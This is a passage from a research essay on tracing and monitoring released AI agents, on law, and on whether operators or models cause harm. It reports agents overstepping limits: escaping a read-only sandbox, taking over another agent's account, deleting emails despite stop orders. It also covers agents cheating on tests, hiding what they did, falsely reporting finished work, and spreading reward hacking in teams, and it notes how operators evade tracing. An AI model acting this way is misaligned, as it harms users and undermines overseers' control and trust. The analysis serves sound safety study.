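| Hacking exercises | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

In targeted rewriting, the operator knows every feature the authorised party might choose, but not which five it chose, so the operator tries to replace them all. This works well in conversations because a short message expresses each feature in only a few places. A web page repeats its purpose in headings, menus and text, so some traces usually survive.

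Hiding has drawbacks, though. When the researchers used nine features in conversations, targeted rewriting reduced the share they found only from 100% to 84.7%. It also doubled the length of the messages and removed 28% of the names in them, which would make it harder for an agent to run a convincing scam. An operator could instead discard every message that contains suspiciously many possible features, but at a strict setting this would discard 84% of ordinary conversations.

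If 10,000 conversations are active during the search window, a false-match rate of 1.5% would flag about 150 innocent sessions alongside the one the provider is looking for. Requiring a match on six of the nine features would reduce this to about 20, but the search would then find only 79% of marked conversations. The authorised party could repeat the test with new features and look for an account that matches every time, which should help unless the same innocent customers keep matching.

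Nobody has yet shown that the method works on a provider's real logs. The conversations were synthetic, and the hacking tests used 15 practice websites. In the web and hacking tests, the marked examples were also longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to find.

The agent also has to read the signal. If it answers messages, the authorised party can write to it. If it only posts insults and never looks at the replies, someone has to guess which page it will visit next and put the signal there.

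The method can't trace an agent whose model runs on the operator's own hardware, because no provider has any logs to search. Chocron and colleagues exclude such agents. They argue that most operators, including criminals, rent models because it is easier and gives them the best capabilities. The method still works if an operator rents an open-weight model from a hosting company. But Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. An operator can therefore avoid being traced by running an open-weight model on their own hardware, with a fairly modest loss in quality.

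### The cost to privacy

Identifiers affect all operators, most of whom do nothing wrong. Chan and colleagues warn that less anonymity could expose people to doxxing (the publication of their private details), discourage whistleblowers and make people less willing to express new ideas. An employee who uses an agent to send evidence of fraud to a journalist could reasonably fear a register of agents and their owners, even a confidential one. Attackers could also use leaked records to find valuable targets, learn which websites an agent visits and plant malicious instructions there.

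An intermediary can reduce these risks by confirming only that a real person is responsible for an agent, without naming that person. Chan and colleagues conclude that linking agents to identities may not be appropriate for every use. That seems sensible, since the case for anonymity is weaker for an agent that moves money for strangers than for one that posts restaurant reviews.

Canaries are less intrusive in normal times, because nobody has to register and the authorised party never sees unrelated sessions. But they depend on providers keeping searchable records of what customers send to their models, and each search covers every customer active in the time window. The provider also keeps the request secret from the operator. A government could misuse the method by putting a signal on a banned news site and asking providers to identify whose agents had read it.

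Chocron and colleagues want providers to accept requests only from authorised parties, keep records that auditors can check, and review each match before acting on it. They also say the threshold for a match should depend on the consequences of a mistake. A wrongly matched customer might not mind a warning email, but losing an account or having their name passed to the police is much worse. These safeguards depend heavily on who decides which parties are authorised, and a provider operating in many countries will probably face some requests it ought to refuse.

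### What the law and the Paris Call require

The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, which most agents use. Faisal (2026), in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*, reports that these rules took effect in August 2025 and that the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of a company's annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself and restrict the model's availability in the EU.

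The Commission's AI Office has begun to use these powers. In October 2026 it sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic after agents hacked outside organisations during the companies' tests. The office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays reporting by Euronews. Its questions covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies, and formal investigations could open that month, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026).

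Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Since the agents were being tested, the outcome may settle little about released agents. The questions about monitoring are more relevant, because a provider that watches its customers' use more closely is more likely to notice a released agent misbehaving.

The rules for general-purpose models do not apply to a private operator who only installs OpenClaw and writes a persona file, because that person is not providing a model. The Act places separate duties on people and organisations that use AI systems, but it exempts individuals whose use is purely personal and non-professional. It is debatable whether running an agent that submits code to public projects as a "social experiment" qualifies. The Commission is most likely to affect private operators indirectly,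 by pressing providers to monitor or cut off their customers, but that would not reach someone running an open-weight model at home.

Governments and companies signed the Paris Call, a declaration of commitments that sets no penalties, on 9 November 2026. In the text, which the Government of the Netherlands published as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers of the most advanced models promise to disclose known risks and to support independent testing "where appropriate". They also promise mechanisms to shut down "model operations within their control". All the signatories recognise the value of sharing information about serious incidents in which people lose control of an AI system.

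Lists of who signed the Paris Call differ. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counts six countries and ten companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Dutch government's copy lists nine countries and nine companies, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omitting the company Sakana AI. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026) reports that others can still sign, which may explain the extra countries. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The Call contains no shared limits on risk, and CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that it is too weak.

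The words "within their control" matter for released agents because they exclude any copy of a model that someone has downloaded. The Call acknowledges the danger of people removing the safeguards from open-weight models but doesn't commit anyone to a particular remedy. It affirms that everyone in the "AI ecosystem" is responsible according to their role, but its specific promises come from governments, researchers and developers. None of these promises requires a private operator to identify an agent, keep its logs or switch it off.

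## The case that operators are at fault, and what the incident counts show

The law requires little of private operators, but some critics blame them for most of the trouble. MJ Rathbun's operator wrote a combative persona file, told the agent to answer comments without asking, and left it running for six days after it attacked Shambaugh. On this view, the operator's carelessness explains the damage, and there is no need to call the agent "rogue".

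### Why some critics reject the word "rogue"

In his Techdirt article *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026), Glyn Moody writes that calling agents “rogue” unhelpfully treats software as if it were human. He argues that the word makes for good headlines but hides more important issues, such as what companies disclose. For example, OpenAI apparently knew for many months that agents escaping its controls had taken over an old German-language wiki, but failed to tell the public.

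*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) makes a scholarly version of the complaint about research on scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that a model's developers or users don't share. It compares this research with attempts in the 1970s to find out whether apes could master language. The ape researchers read human traits into the animals, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory. AI researchers could easily make the same mistakes.

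The case against operators is that an agent can normally use only the tools and credentials somebody gave it, in pursuit of a goal somebody wrote down. If it deletes the wrong files, the useful questions are who let it delete files and who should have been watching. Describing the deletion as rebellion shifts blame away from those people. Fortune (2026) links this to "accountability laundering", an idea associated with Kate Crawford, a research professor at the University of Southern California. The phrase suggests passing a decision through a machine until no person seems responsible for it.

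Even experts write careless instructions. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* relays Anthropic's explanation of one test that went wrong: the instructions said there was no internet access and didn't limit what Claude could access, so Claude treated the real systems it found as part of the exercise.

### A trading program and an inbox

Automated systems caused disasters long before language models. On 1 August 2012, a program at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than 4 million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes, when it was meant to fill 212. The SEC (2013), the US securities regulator, traced the fault to code that the firm had moved in 2005. The move left a disused function unable to recognise when an order was complete, but the firm kept the function in the program. In late July 2012, staff installed new code incorrectly, and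 some orders then triggered the broken function. Knight Capital eventually lost more than $460 million.

The SEC blamed Knight Capital, which had no adequate check to compare outgoing orders with incoming ones. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but the firm did not act on them. It had not designed the emails as alerts, which was also its failure. In its safety reviews, the firm had mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked, and had given too little thought to what would happen if the program malfunctioned. It paid a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

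A more recent case involves Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab. Her OpenClaw agent worked well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox, according to TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026). In February 2026 she connected it to her main inbox and asked it to suggest emails to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". It deleted more than 200 emails. Krebs on Security (2026) describes screenshots of her ordering it to stop. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was on.

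According to the AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* page, Yue's explanation is that the agent lost her instruction during context compaction, when the program shortens an older part of the conversation to make room for new text. A larger inbox produces more text, so weeks of testing on a small one might never have revealed the problem.

Yue was partly at fault for giving the agent the power to delete and relying on a sentence in a chat to restrain it. A read-only credential would have prevented the loss, which is probably the most useful lesson of the case. But Yue also tested the agent, gave a clear instruction and noticed the problem while it was happening, which is more care than most people take. If that much care isn't enough, some of the fault lies with the program's designers, since they decided what compaction could remove.

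Compaction also doesn't explain why the agent didn't obey her orders to stop, because she sent them after the deletions began. The orders may have waited in a queue until the agent finished, which would be an ordinary software fault, much like Knight Capital's. Or the model may have read them and continued, which would be harder to blame on anyone's settings.

### METR's catalogue of 44 incidents

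If agents did only what loose permissions and vague instructions allowed, nobody would find an agent that knowingly broke a clear limit. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has collected 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* draws on these sources:

| Source | Incidents |
|---|---|
| METR's own tests of what models can do | 18 |
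| Anthropic's published reports on its models | 21 |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Companies that shared incidents anonymously | 2 |

METR believes most of the 24 published incidents happened during real use. It excluded tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, which addresses the common objection that this kind of evidence comes from such tests.

METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) defines the two scales on which METR scores each incident. Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond the user's intended limits, for example by breaking out of a sandbox. Deception covers what the agent did to avoid detection, such as lying to the user or erasing evidence. Both scales have four tiers, based on how much oversight someone would have needed to catch or stop the agent. The tiers range from staying within the bounds of the task to resisting people who are actively investigating the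 agent or trying to shut it down.

Of the 44 incidents, 25 involve both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. These are the hardest cases to blame on operators alone. A vague instruction can lead an agent to do too much, but it doesn't explain why the agent hid what it had done. Inexperience doesn't explain the 18 incidents from METR's own tests either, because the people who set up those agents do so professionally.

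No agent in the 44 incidents took effective steps to disable a monitor or erase its logs, and METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every incident. This supports the case against operators, because an operator who skips routine monitoring shares the blame for what it would have caught. But METR could only catalogue incidents that somebody had noticed, and an agent that wiped its logs might never appear on the list. METR acknowledges that companies may have missed or withheld much worse incidents.

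The catalogue also can't show how common such behaviour is. METR found more than 100 solutions in its own tests that it considered cheating, and kept the ones that looked most interesting in a quick review.

### Counting what people post online

For a much larger count, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, searched posts on X from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. They work at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London. They looked for posts that mentioned AI together with either suspicious behaviour or a shocked reaction, and that included an image or a link to a chat. Most of the evidence consists of screenshots of conversations. Language models then did most of the sorting:

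| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Posts that matched the search | 3,391,950 |
| Posts that a cheap model considered possibly relevant | 183,420 |
| Posts that Claude Opus 4.6 scored at least 5 out of 9 | 895 |
| Separate incidents after merging duplicates | 698 |

The researchers told the cheap model to keep anything doubtful and told Claude to be conservative. To check the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts by hand. Agreement was 0.70 between the two experts and 0.77 between Claude and the experts' agreed ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Claude's scores are therefore about as consistent as human ones, although 52 posts is a small test.

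A score of 5 means a screenshot or transcript looks more like misbehaviour than an ordinary error, but is incomplete, minor or somewhat doubtful. About three-quarters of the incidents scored exactly 5, and only 30 scored 7 or more. Only MJ Rathbun's attack scored 8. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that the agent acted outside its operator's intentions, whereas Shambaugh put the chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack at 20%.

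Some of the incidents are difficult to blame on the operator. In two of them, the agent got around a limit the operator had set. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running in a sandbox where it could only read files, noted this limit in its reasoning, then raised its own permissions and wrote a file. Another agent, whose operator had revoked its access to the chat service Discord, took over a second agent's account to keep posting.

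In one of the most damaging incidents, a user asked Google's Antigravity to clear a cache, and it deleted an entire drive that held years of photographs. In another, a stranger asked an agent in charge of a cryptocurrency fund for a small amount, and it gave them tokens worth about $270,000. Shaffer Shane and colleagues concede that misunderstanding and gullibility may explain these cases better than any hidden aim. An operator could have prevented both with tighter permissions.

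The sample is biased because X attracts technology professionals, employees often can't share their work, and people tend to post dramatic failures. Anyone can fake a screenshot. The person posting is often the one who set up the agent, and so has a reason to show the agent's worst line and leave out any sloppy instruction of their own.

### What a count without a denominator can show

The number of incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, which is 4.9 times as many. That sounds as if agents were getting worse, but a count of reports combines several things:

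incidents counted = agent runs × share that go wrong × share of those that people post and the search finds

Suppose people ran 3.5 times as many agents by March and were 1.4 times as likely to post about a failure. The incident count would be 4.9 times as high (3.5 × 1.4) even if each run were as safe as before. Calculating an incident rate requires the number of runs, which is missing.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues tried to account for greater interest in the subject. The number of posts about scheming, measured as those that passed the first stage of sorting, grew only 1.7-fold, so incidents grew nearly three times as fast. An increase in the number of agents could explain that difference too. OpenClaw and several models built for agent work came out during the period, so the number of runs could easily have tripled. The researchers list wider use, more capable models, changes in reporting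 and changes in the models' tendencies as possible causes, but don't claim to know how much each contributed.

Newer figures have the same problem. The centre now runs a Loss of Control Observatory with British government funding. It recorded 306 incidents in July 2026, up from 158 in June, and 1,664 for the year so far, according to Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026). The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) treats July as a record. But the earlier paper counted 319 incidents in the 32 days to 12 March, about twice the number for June, so incidents haven't risen steadily unless the counting method changed.

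Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* used a different search and lists 3,607 incidents that users reported on sites such as GitHub and Hacker News. It labels them reports, not verified events. The most common category is overeagerness, at 43%. Nearly four-fifths of the incidents did little or no lasting damage, while 121 caused severe harm. AI companies hold far more material than any public list. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Frontier AI ‘Incidents’ go from a Trickle to a Flood*, cites an Axios report from September that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of episodes.

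These counts are still useful, because one well-documented case is enough to refute the claim that something never happens, and a collection of cases can reveal kinds of failure nobody had thought to test. But no number of cases can show whether an agent is likely to misbehave on a given day.

### Live agents with few restrictions

Ash disabled its own email in an experiment that Shapira and colleagues designed to find examples of failures rather than measure their rate, since one example is enough to show that a weakness exists.

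The study's set-up supports the case against operators. The agents had no restrictions on their tools and could run any shell command, in some cases with full administrator rights. Shapira and colleagues place them at level 2 on a scale of autonomy from 0 to 5. Agents at this level can complete parts of a task alone but can't reliably recognise when a task is beyond their ability or when they should defer to their owner. Humans chose to give them this access, and humans also started most of the agents' actions during the study.

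The researchers use phrases such as "the agent believed" only as shorthand for what they observed, and they reserve "responsibility" for people and institutions. This is close to Moody's position, and they still documented eleven failures. "Rogue" can also serve as shorthand if it means only that an agent acted outside what people allowed.

Loose permissions were only part of the problem, because something in the model also affected what happened. Agents falsely reported that they had finished work, and an operator who believed them would not have been reckless. Agents also refused some dangerous requests that they had the access to carry out. One wouldn't help forge the sender of an email, and another kept to the approved way of changing data when someone pushed it to edit the files directly.

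The researchers didn't run Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus through the same fixed set of tests, so the study can't show which model was safer.

### The same tasks with different models

The security company Gray Swan did make that comparison, in a public tracker of safety tests it launched in December 2026. One of the tests measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) explains that each model works through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, crossing a boundary, or reaching the goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one run, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100 MB file another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

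Most of the following rates come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, and Faisal gives the last:

| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Unlike the posts on X, these figures show how often each model cheated. Every model faced the same scenarios, so a careless operator can't explain why the last model cheated nearly 80 times as often as the first. Poor instructions might make every model cheat more, but the gap between models has to come mainly from the models themselves, or possibly from the software that connects them to their tools. If an operator's own tasks tempted GPT-6.2 Astra as often as these did, even its low rate would give about a 55% chance of at least one cheat in 100 runs.

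Clear rules don't remove the problem either. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in all its capability tests. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the institute gave five OpenAI and Anthropic models the same hacking exercises, with clear rules and a defined route to the solution. All five tried to get around the rules, sometimes by doing things they explicitly prohibited. GPT-5.4 had a cheating rate of 14.1%.

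Somebody who blames operators can reply that operators choose the model. That is fair now that comparable figures exist, but few operators had them before. This reply also extends the blame to the company that trained the model, so someone who rejects the word "rogue" can accept all of this evidence. The evidence does rule out the narrower claim that the agent simply reflects its operator's settings.

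The same model can also behave very differently depending on its surroundings. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing that a teammate had cheated and had the work accepted. Most agents still copied the cheat when it was labelled "rejected" instead of "accepted". The cheating also carried over to a new problem with no examples in view, where the rate was 70% among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat and 32% among those that had seen an empty record.

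Operators decide whether agents work in teams and how much each agent can see of the others' work, so these results support part of the case against operators. But an operator who had carefully tested each agent alone would have had almost no warning, much as Yue had none from her test inbox.

### Data that could separate the causes

To find out how much the model and the operator each contribute, someone has to vary both. The following rates are invented, in incidents per 100,000 runs:

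| | Narrow permissions | Broad permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2 | 4 |
| Model B | 20 | 200 |

The two rows differ and so do the two columns, so both the model and the operator affect the risk. Model B is ten times as risky as Model A with narrow permissions and fifty times as risky with broad ones, which means the worst results come from a bad model and a careless operator together. Something like this pattern seems most likely, because both models and their surroundings strongly affect cheating in tests.

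Records of real use aren't enough to fill in such a table, because operators choose their own models. If hobbyists prefer a cheap model and also grant broad permissions, that model will look dangerous even if the permissions cause all the harm. Random assignment avoids this problem. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds detectable shortcuts into coding tasks, so that a program can recognise cheating without a human or another model judging it. It tests leading models under prompts that give different amounts of information about the shortcut. The same approach could directly test the effect of careless instructions. If a clear prompt stopped every model from cheating, including in ways the prompt didn't mention, the case that operators are at fault would be much stronger.

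For released agents, the best evidence would be a random sample of ordinary runs, including those nobody complained about. *We should start looking for scheming in the wild* proposes watching for scheming in everyday use while protecting customers' privacy. Model providers could draw such a sample from the calls they serve, but they would miss agents running open-weight models on operators' own hardware. The sample would need to be large, because if reviewers check 3,000 random runs and find no incidents, they can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 1 in 1,000. At Model B's lower rate of 20 per 100,000, they would need 50,000 runs to expect ten incidents.

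Each incident record should also include the agent's permissions, its persona file and the instructions as the model received them. In Yue's case, this would show whether her orders to stop reached the model while it was still deleting emails. The observatory wants AI companies to monitor and disclose serious incidents. That would help, but the companies would also have to publish the number of runs, broken down by model and permissions. Otherwise the new figures, like a count of posts on X, would not show how often incidents happen.

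## Does a change of personality predict harmful action?

Incident records that included the agent's persona file would also help show whether personality changes predict harm, which counting incidents can't do. People who want to monitor an agent's personality expect it to change before the agent does harm, while those who prefer to monitor actions suspect that most personality changes are only changes in tone.

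### What a useful warning needs

A change of personality can serve as a warning only if it comes before the harmful act and if runs with such a change go wrong noticeably more often than runs without one. If an agent first sounds hostile in the post that attacks someone, nobody has time to react. As far as its blog shows, MJ Rathbun's first hostile post was the attack on Shambaugh.

How often a persona alarm goes off in harmless runs matters because serious harm is rare. Suppose 10 runs in 10,000 end in harm, and the alarm goes off in eight of those and in 5% of the harmless runs. That makes about 500 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 64 comes from a harmful run. An operator could still use the alarm to decide which runs to read, since a flagged run is about 16 times as likely as an average one to be harmful. But if the alarm went off in 70% of harmless runs, a flagged run would be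 only slightly more likely than average to be harmful.

Two earlier results come close to meeting these conditions. In OpenAI's work on emergent misalignment, the "toxic persona" feature became active before the model's answers turned bad, though this happened during training. Lu and colleagues had models play a role in one answer and then asked an unrelated harmful question. The further the first answer was from the assistant persona, the more often the second was harmful, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. That accounts for only about 15% to 27% of the variation, although models that stayed close to the assistant persona very rarely gave harmful answers. In both cases the harm was text, and neither result shows an agent with tools taking a harmful action that nobody had asked for.

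### Questioning a copy of the agent

In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured persona drift in real agent work. They collected 57 long sessions from 29 people who had used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex CLI, mostly to write software.

Asking an agent about itself during a job would change the job, so the researchers copied the conversation at a chosen point, asked the copy a question and then discarded the copy. This let them take many measurements from one session without any of them affecting the next. They wrote 25 questions, but their main results use five about coding, such as "What's your favorite programming language and why?" Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored each answer from 0 to 3. An answer that disclaimed any personal preference scored 3, and one that simply named Python and praised it scored 0.

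A long text can affect a model's answers whatever it contains. As a control, the researchers asked the same questions after filler, which was meaningless placeholder text with the same length and pattern of turns as the real session. They defined the drift gap as:

drift gap = average over the questions of (score after filler − score after the real session)

Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, averaged 2.23 after filler and 1.40 after the real session, so its drift gap was 0.83.

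Ding and colleagues gave the same 9,643-step session to 23 models from ten organisations and questioned all but one of the models at 12 points. Seventeen models had a gap of at least 0.30, a tenth of the scale. Neither a model's maker nor whether it was a reasoning model predicted the size of the gap. Simple factual questions, such as 7 times 8, showed almost no gap, so the models hadn't just become worse at answering.

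A small gap doesn't always mean a stable assistant. Claude Opus 4.1 had a gap of −0.05, but it scored only 0.88 even after filler, so it had little of the cautious manner to lose. The gap also varies widely among newer models. In a later test on ten sessions, it was 1.20 for Claude Opus 5, 0.16 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.01 for GPT-6.

Drift appeared early. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of 0.68 after a single step, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached the same figure by step 25. Across all 57 sessions, the gap was present at the first measurement and then shrank slightly. If an alarm comes on at step 25 and stays on for thousands of steps, an operator can't use it to identify which of those steps is dangerous.

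Compacting the conversation did not reset the drift. Across 169 compactions, the gap changed by an average of −0.03, which is too small to matter. If the persona score hardly changes during compaction, it probably wouldn't show that an instruction like Summer Yue's had been lost.

The size of the drift is uncertain because it depends on the judge. When five models judged answers from the 57 sessions, their average gaps ranged from −0.116 to 0.166, so they disagreed even about the direction. Simple counts of features such as hedging and length also showed the shift, which suggests it is real. But the 23-model comparison used a session that Claude produced, so it partly tested whether other models would adopt Claude's manner. Text from shuffled or unrelated sessions caused about as much drift as the real session did, so the drift is weak evidence of what happened in a particular session.

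### Worse formatting and better tool calls

Ding and colleagues also checked whether drifted models did worse work. They asked the models for a single command with no introduction or formatting, and compared the answers after the real session with those after filler. The drift gaps and lengths below come from the main session, while the fall in obedience combines three sessions.

| Model | Drift gap | Fall in answers that obeyed the format | Length of answers compared with filler |
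|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.83 | 52.9 points | 2.3 times |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.72 | 20.3 points | 6.8 times |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.63 | 37.9 points | 7.5 times |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | −0.05 | 17.5 points | 7.9 times |

All four models broke the format more often after the real session, and the increase was largest for Haiku, which drifted most. But Opus 4.1 had no measurable drift, and it also broke the format more often and had the largest increase in length. Four models are too few to prove much, but if the persona score can't reliably predict a formatting fault, it seems unlikely to predict sabotage.

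Three models continued the work from 25 points in the original transcript, and the researchers compared each model's next tool call with the original one. The calls matched more closely when the models had read the real session than when they had read an equally long extract from an unrelated session.

Ding and colleagues attribute this to information about the task, since the real session contained the file names, error messages and code that the next call needed. For Sonnet 4.6, the advantage was 0.324 when the recent work was the same type as the next step, but only 0.024 when it wasn't. The same text gave the model useful facts and made it chattier, but only the facts improved the tool calls. Once the researchers counted missing and unusable calls as failures, the improvement was statistically significant for only one of the three models.

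None of these tests recorded whether an agent did anything harmful. They show that one cause can change both an agent's persona and its actions, even when the persona doesn't indicate whether those actions are good or bad.

### The anchor and the placebo

The researchers tried to correct drift with an "anchor", an exchange of about 78 tokens inserted before the question. In it, they tell the model that it is an AI assistant and that "you don't have aesthetic preferences", then give an example of a bare command. The anchor raised nearly every model's persona score almost to the maximum. This result is less impressive than it sounds because several of the questions are about preferences, and the anchor supplies the expected answer.

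Ding and colleagues also tested placebos with the same four-message structure but no mention of identity. One asked for unit conversions, such as two kilometres into metres. These are the results for Claude Sonnet 5, with formats that the anchor didn't demonstrate:

| Inserted text | Persona score (0–3) | Answers that obeyed a strict format |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.54 | 82.1% |
| Unit-conversion placebo | 2.00 | 89.4% |
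| Anchor | 2.91 | 90.2% |

The anchor reminded the model what it was, while the placebo was a fresh, orderly exchange without that reminder. The placebo produced about a third of the anchor's improvement in persona and nearly all of its improvement in formatting, which suggests that the reminder mainly changed how the model described itself. An operator who tested only the anchor might wrongly conclude that restoring the persona had fixed the formatting.

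The researchers also steered the open-weight Qwen 3 32B back towards the assistant end of the Assistant Axis. The internal reading recovered but the persona score didn't, so two monitors meant to measure the assistant persona could give conflicting results for the same agent.

### Separating style from substance

Brennan and Cheong argue that a persona that changes only an agent's style doesn't change its behaviour. When they asked their sceptical and earnest characters about a coworker who kept taking credit for the user's work, both suggested a calm, direct conversation, but only the sceptical one advised collecting evidence before going to a manager. The persona changed the details of the advice but not the main recommendation, although each character answered each prompt only once.

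Style also seems to be much easier to change than substance. In *AgentHabit*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) told the open-weight model Gemma 4 12B to adopt behaviours it rarely showed. Heavy use of decorative symbols rose from 3.2% to 96.5%, while citing sources throughout an answer rose only from 3.2% to 8.5%. The requested way of handling missing information stayed at 1.6%. An operator who edits a persona file may see an immediate change in how the agent writes and wrongly assume that it will work differently too.

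A persona can influence an agent's actions more if it describes conduct. Brennan and Cheong built a system in which six personas search an archive of about 6,900 documents. They realised that two of their early characters, a legal scholar and a Socratic questioner, would probably search for much the same things despite sounding different, so they replaced the early characters with personas defined by how they search. One looks for collaboration between researchers and gives less weight to documents with a single author. MJ Rathbun's persona file contained both kinds of instruction. It called the agent a "scientific programming God", which mainly concerns its self-image, and told it not to let anyone "bully or intimidate" it, which affects how it treats people who reject its work.

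The archive system also went wrong before anyone used it. After Brennan and Cheong moved it to a new development environment, three of the six personas were missing, replaced by three that nobody had specified. An AI assistant in that environment had apparently written the replacements, and several combined ethnic names with stereotyped roles. A monitor that used the system's first week as its baseline would have treated the wrong personas as normal. Comparing the installed files with the approved ones would have revealed the problem immediately.

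### Asking the agent about itself

Questionnaires would give operators a convenient way to check an agent's persona, if they worked. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Personality Illusion* by giving 12 models standard personality questionnaires and then tasks that measured their behaviour. One task tested willingness to take risks by having the model choose how many cards to turn over in a gambling game. Another tested sycophancy by having the model answer a moral dilemma and then showing it that a user disagreed.

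Only about 24% of the links between traits and behaviour were statistically significant. Of those, 52% were in the direction that research on people would suggest, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Telling a model to be agreeable made it describe itself as much more agreeable but had little or no consistent effect on its sycophancy.

The questions may have been too general. A follow-up, *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026), asked 11 models about the exact behaviour it then tested, such as whether they intended to turn over cards carefully. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the correlation between answers and behaviour averaged 0.40 across the tests of risk, sycophancy and honesty, similar to the figure for people. When they were in separate conversations, nine of the 11 models showed no positive link.

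The result also depended on the behaviour. The correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.53 for honesty, but from 0.47 to about zero for sycophancy. A likely explanation is that a stated intention works like an instruction while it remains in the model's context. An operator who interviews an agent in one session may therefore learn little about how readily it will give in to someone in another. The answers can even be misleading, since models that expressed a stronger intention to avoid stereotypes then gave more stereotyped responses.

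Song and colleagues found a similar problem in agents doing everyday tasks with tools such as web search. They compared how 14 models described their own habits with what the models most often did, covering 23 habits such as when they ask the user questions. The descriptions were right for 50.9% of the habits, compared with 33.3% for random guessing.

The habits were fairly stable, though. Song and colleagues built profiles of 18 models from their actions. A profile based on only 10% of the tasks most closely matched the same model's profile on the other tasks about 80% of the time. Agents seem to have something like a character in the way they work, and a monitor can measure it from the record of their actions. Their descriptions of themselves are much less reliable. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026) similarly note in *Machine Psychometrics* that a model can write "I may be wrong" while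 remaining badly overconfident.

### Cheating in company

Vaid's experiments come closer to real misconduct. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade code written just to satisfy the test and told the agent to stop and explain if it couldn't finish. Working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams, where agents could read a record of their teammates' work, 4% cheated when everything in the record was honest, and 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted.

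Small changes to the text had large effects. When Vaid told agents working alone that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated. Of 68 agents that had an empty team record and weren't told this, 4 cheated. In another experiment, adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance of a teammate's cheat cut copying from 96% to 68%.

The results also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat.

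Vaid did not measure persona. The closest measure came from probing the internals of one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, for signs that it treated cheating as permitted. On a scale from 0 (working alone) to 1 (told that cheating was allowed), the average was 0.49 after a cheat labelled as accepted and 0.35 after the same cheat without a label. The margins of error overlap, and a sense of permission isn't the same as a change of character. A friendly employee may start to pad expense claims because colleagues do, without becoming any less friendly.

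The study therefore shows that an agent's behaviour can change through contact with other agents, but it leaves the persona question open. Vaid found that the habit mostly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, which suggests that the cause was largely what the first agent had just read. An operator could have looked for that cause directly by checking the shared record for accepted cheats before other agents opened it.

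Memory can also change an agent's actions without any obvious change of persona. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) examines cases in which an agent applies a harmless stored personal preference to a task where it is irrelevant, and so changes the details of a tool call.

### Which signals deserve an alarm

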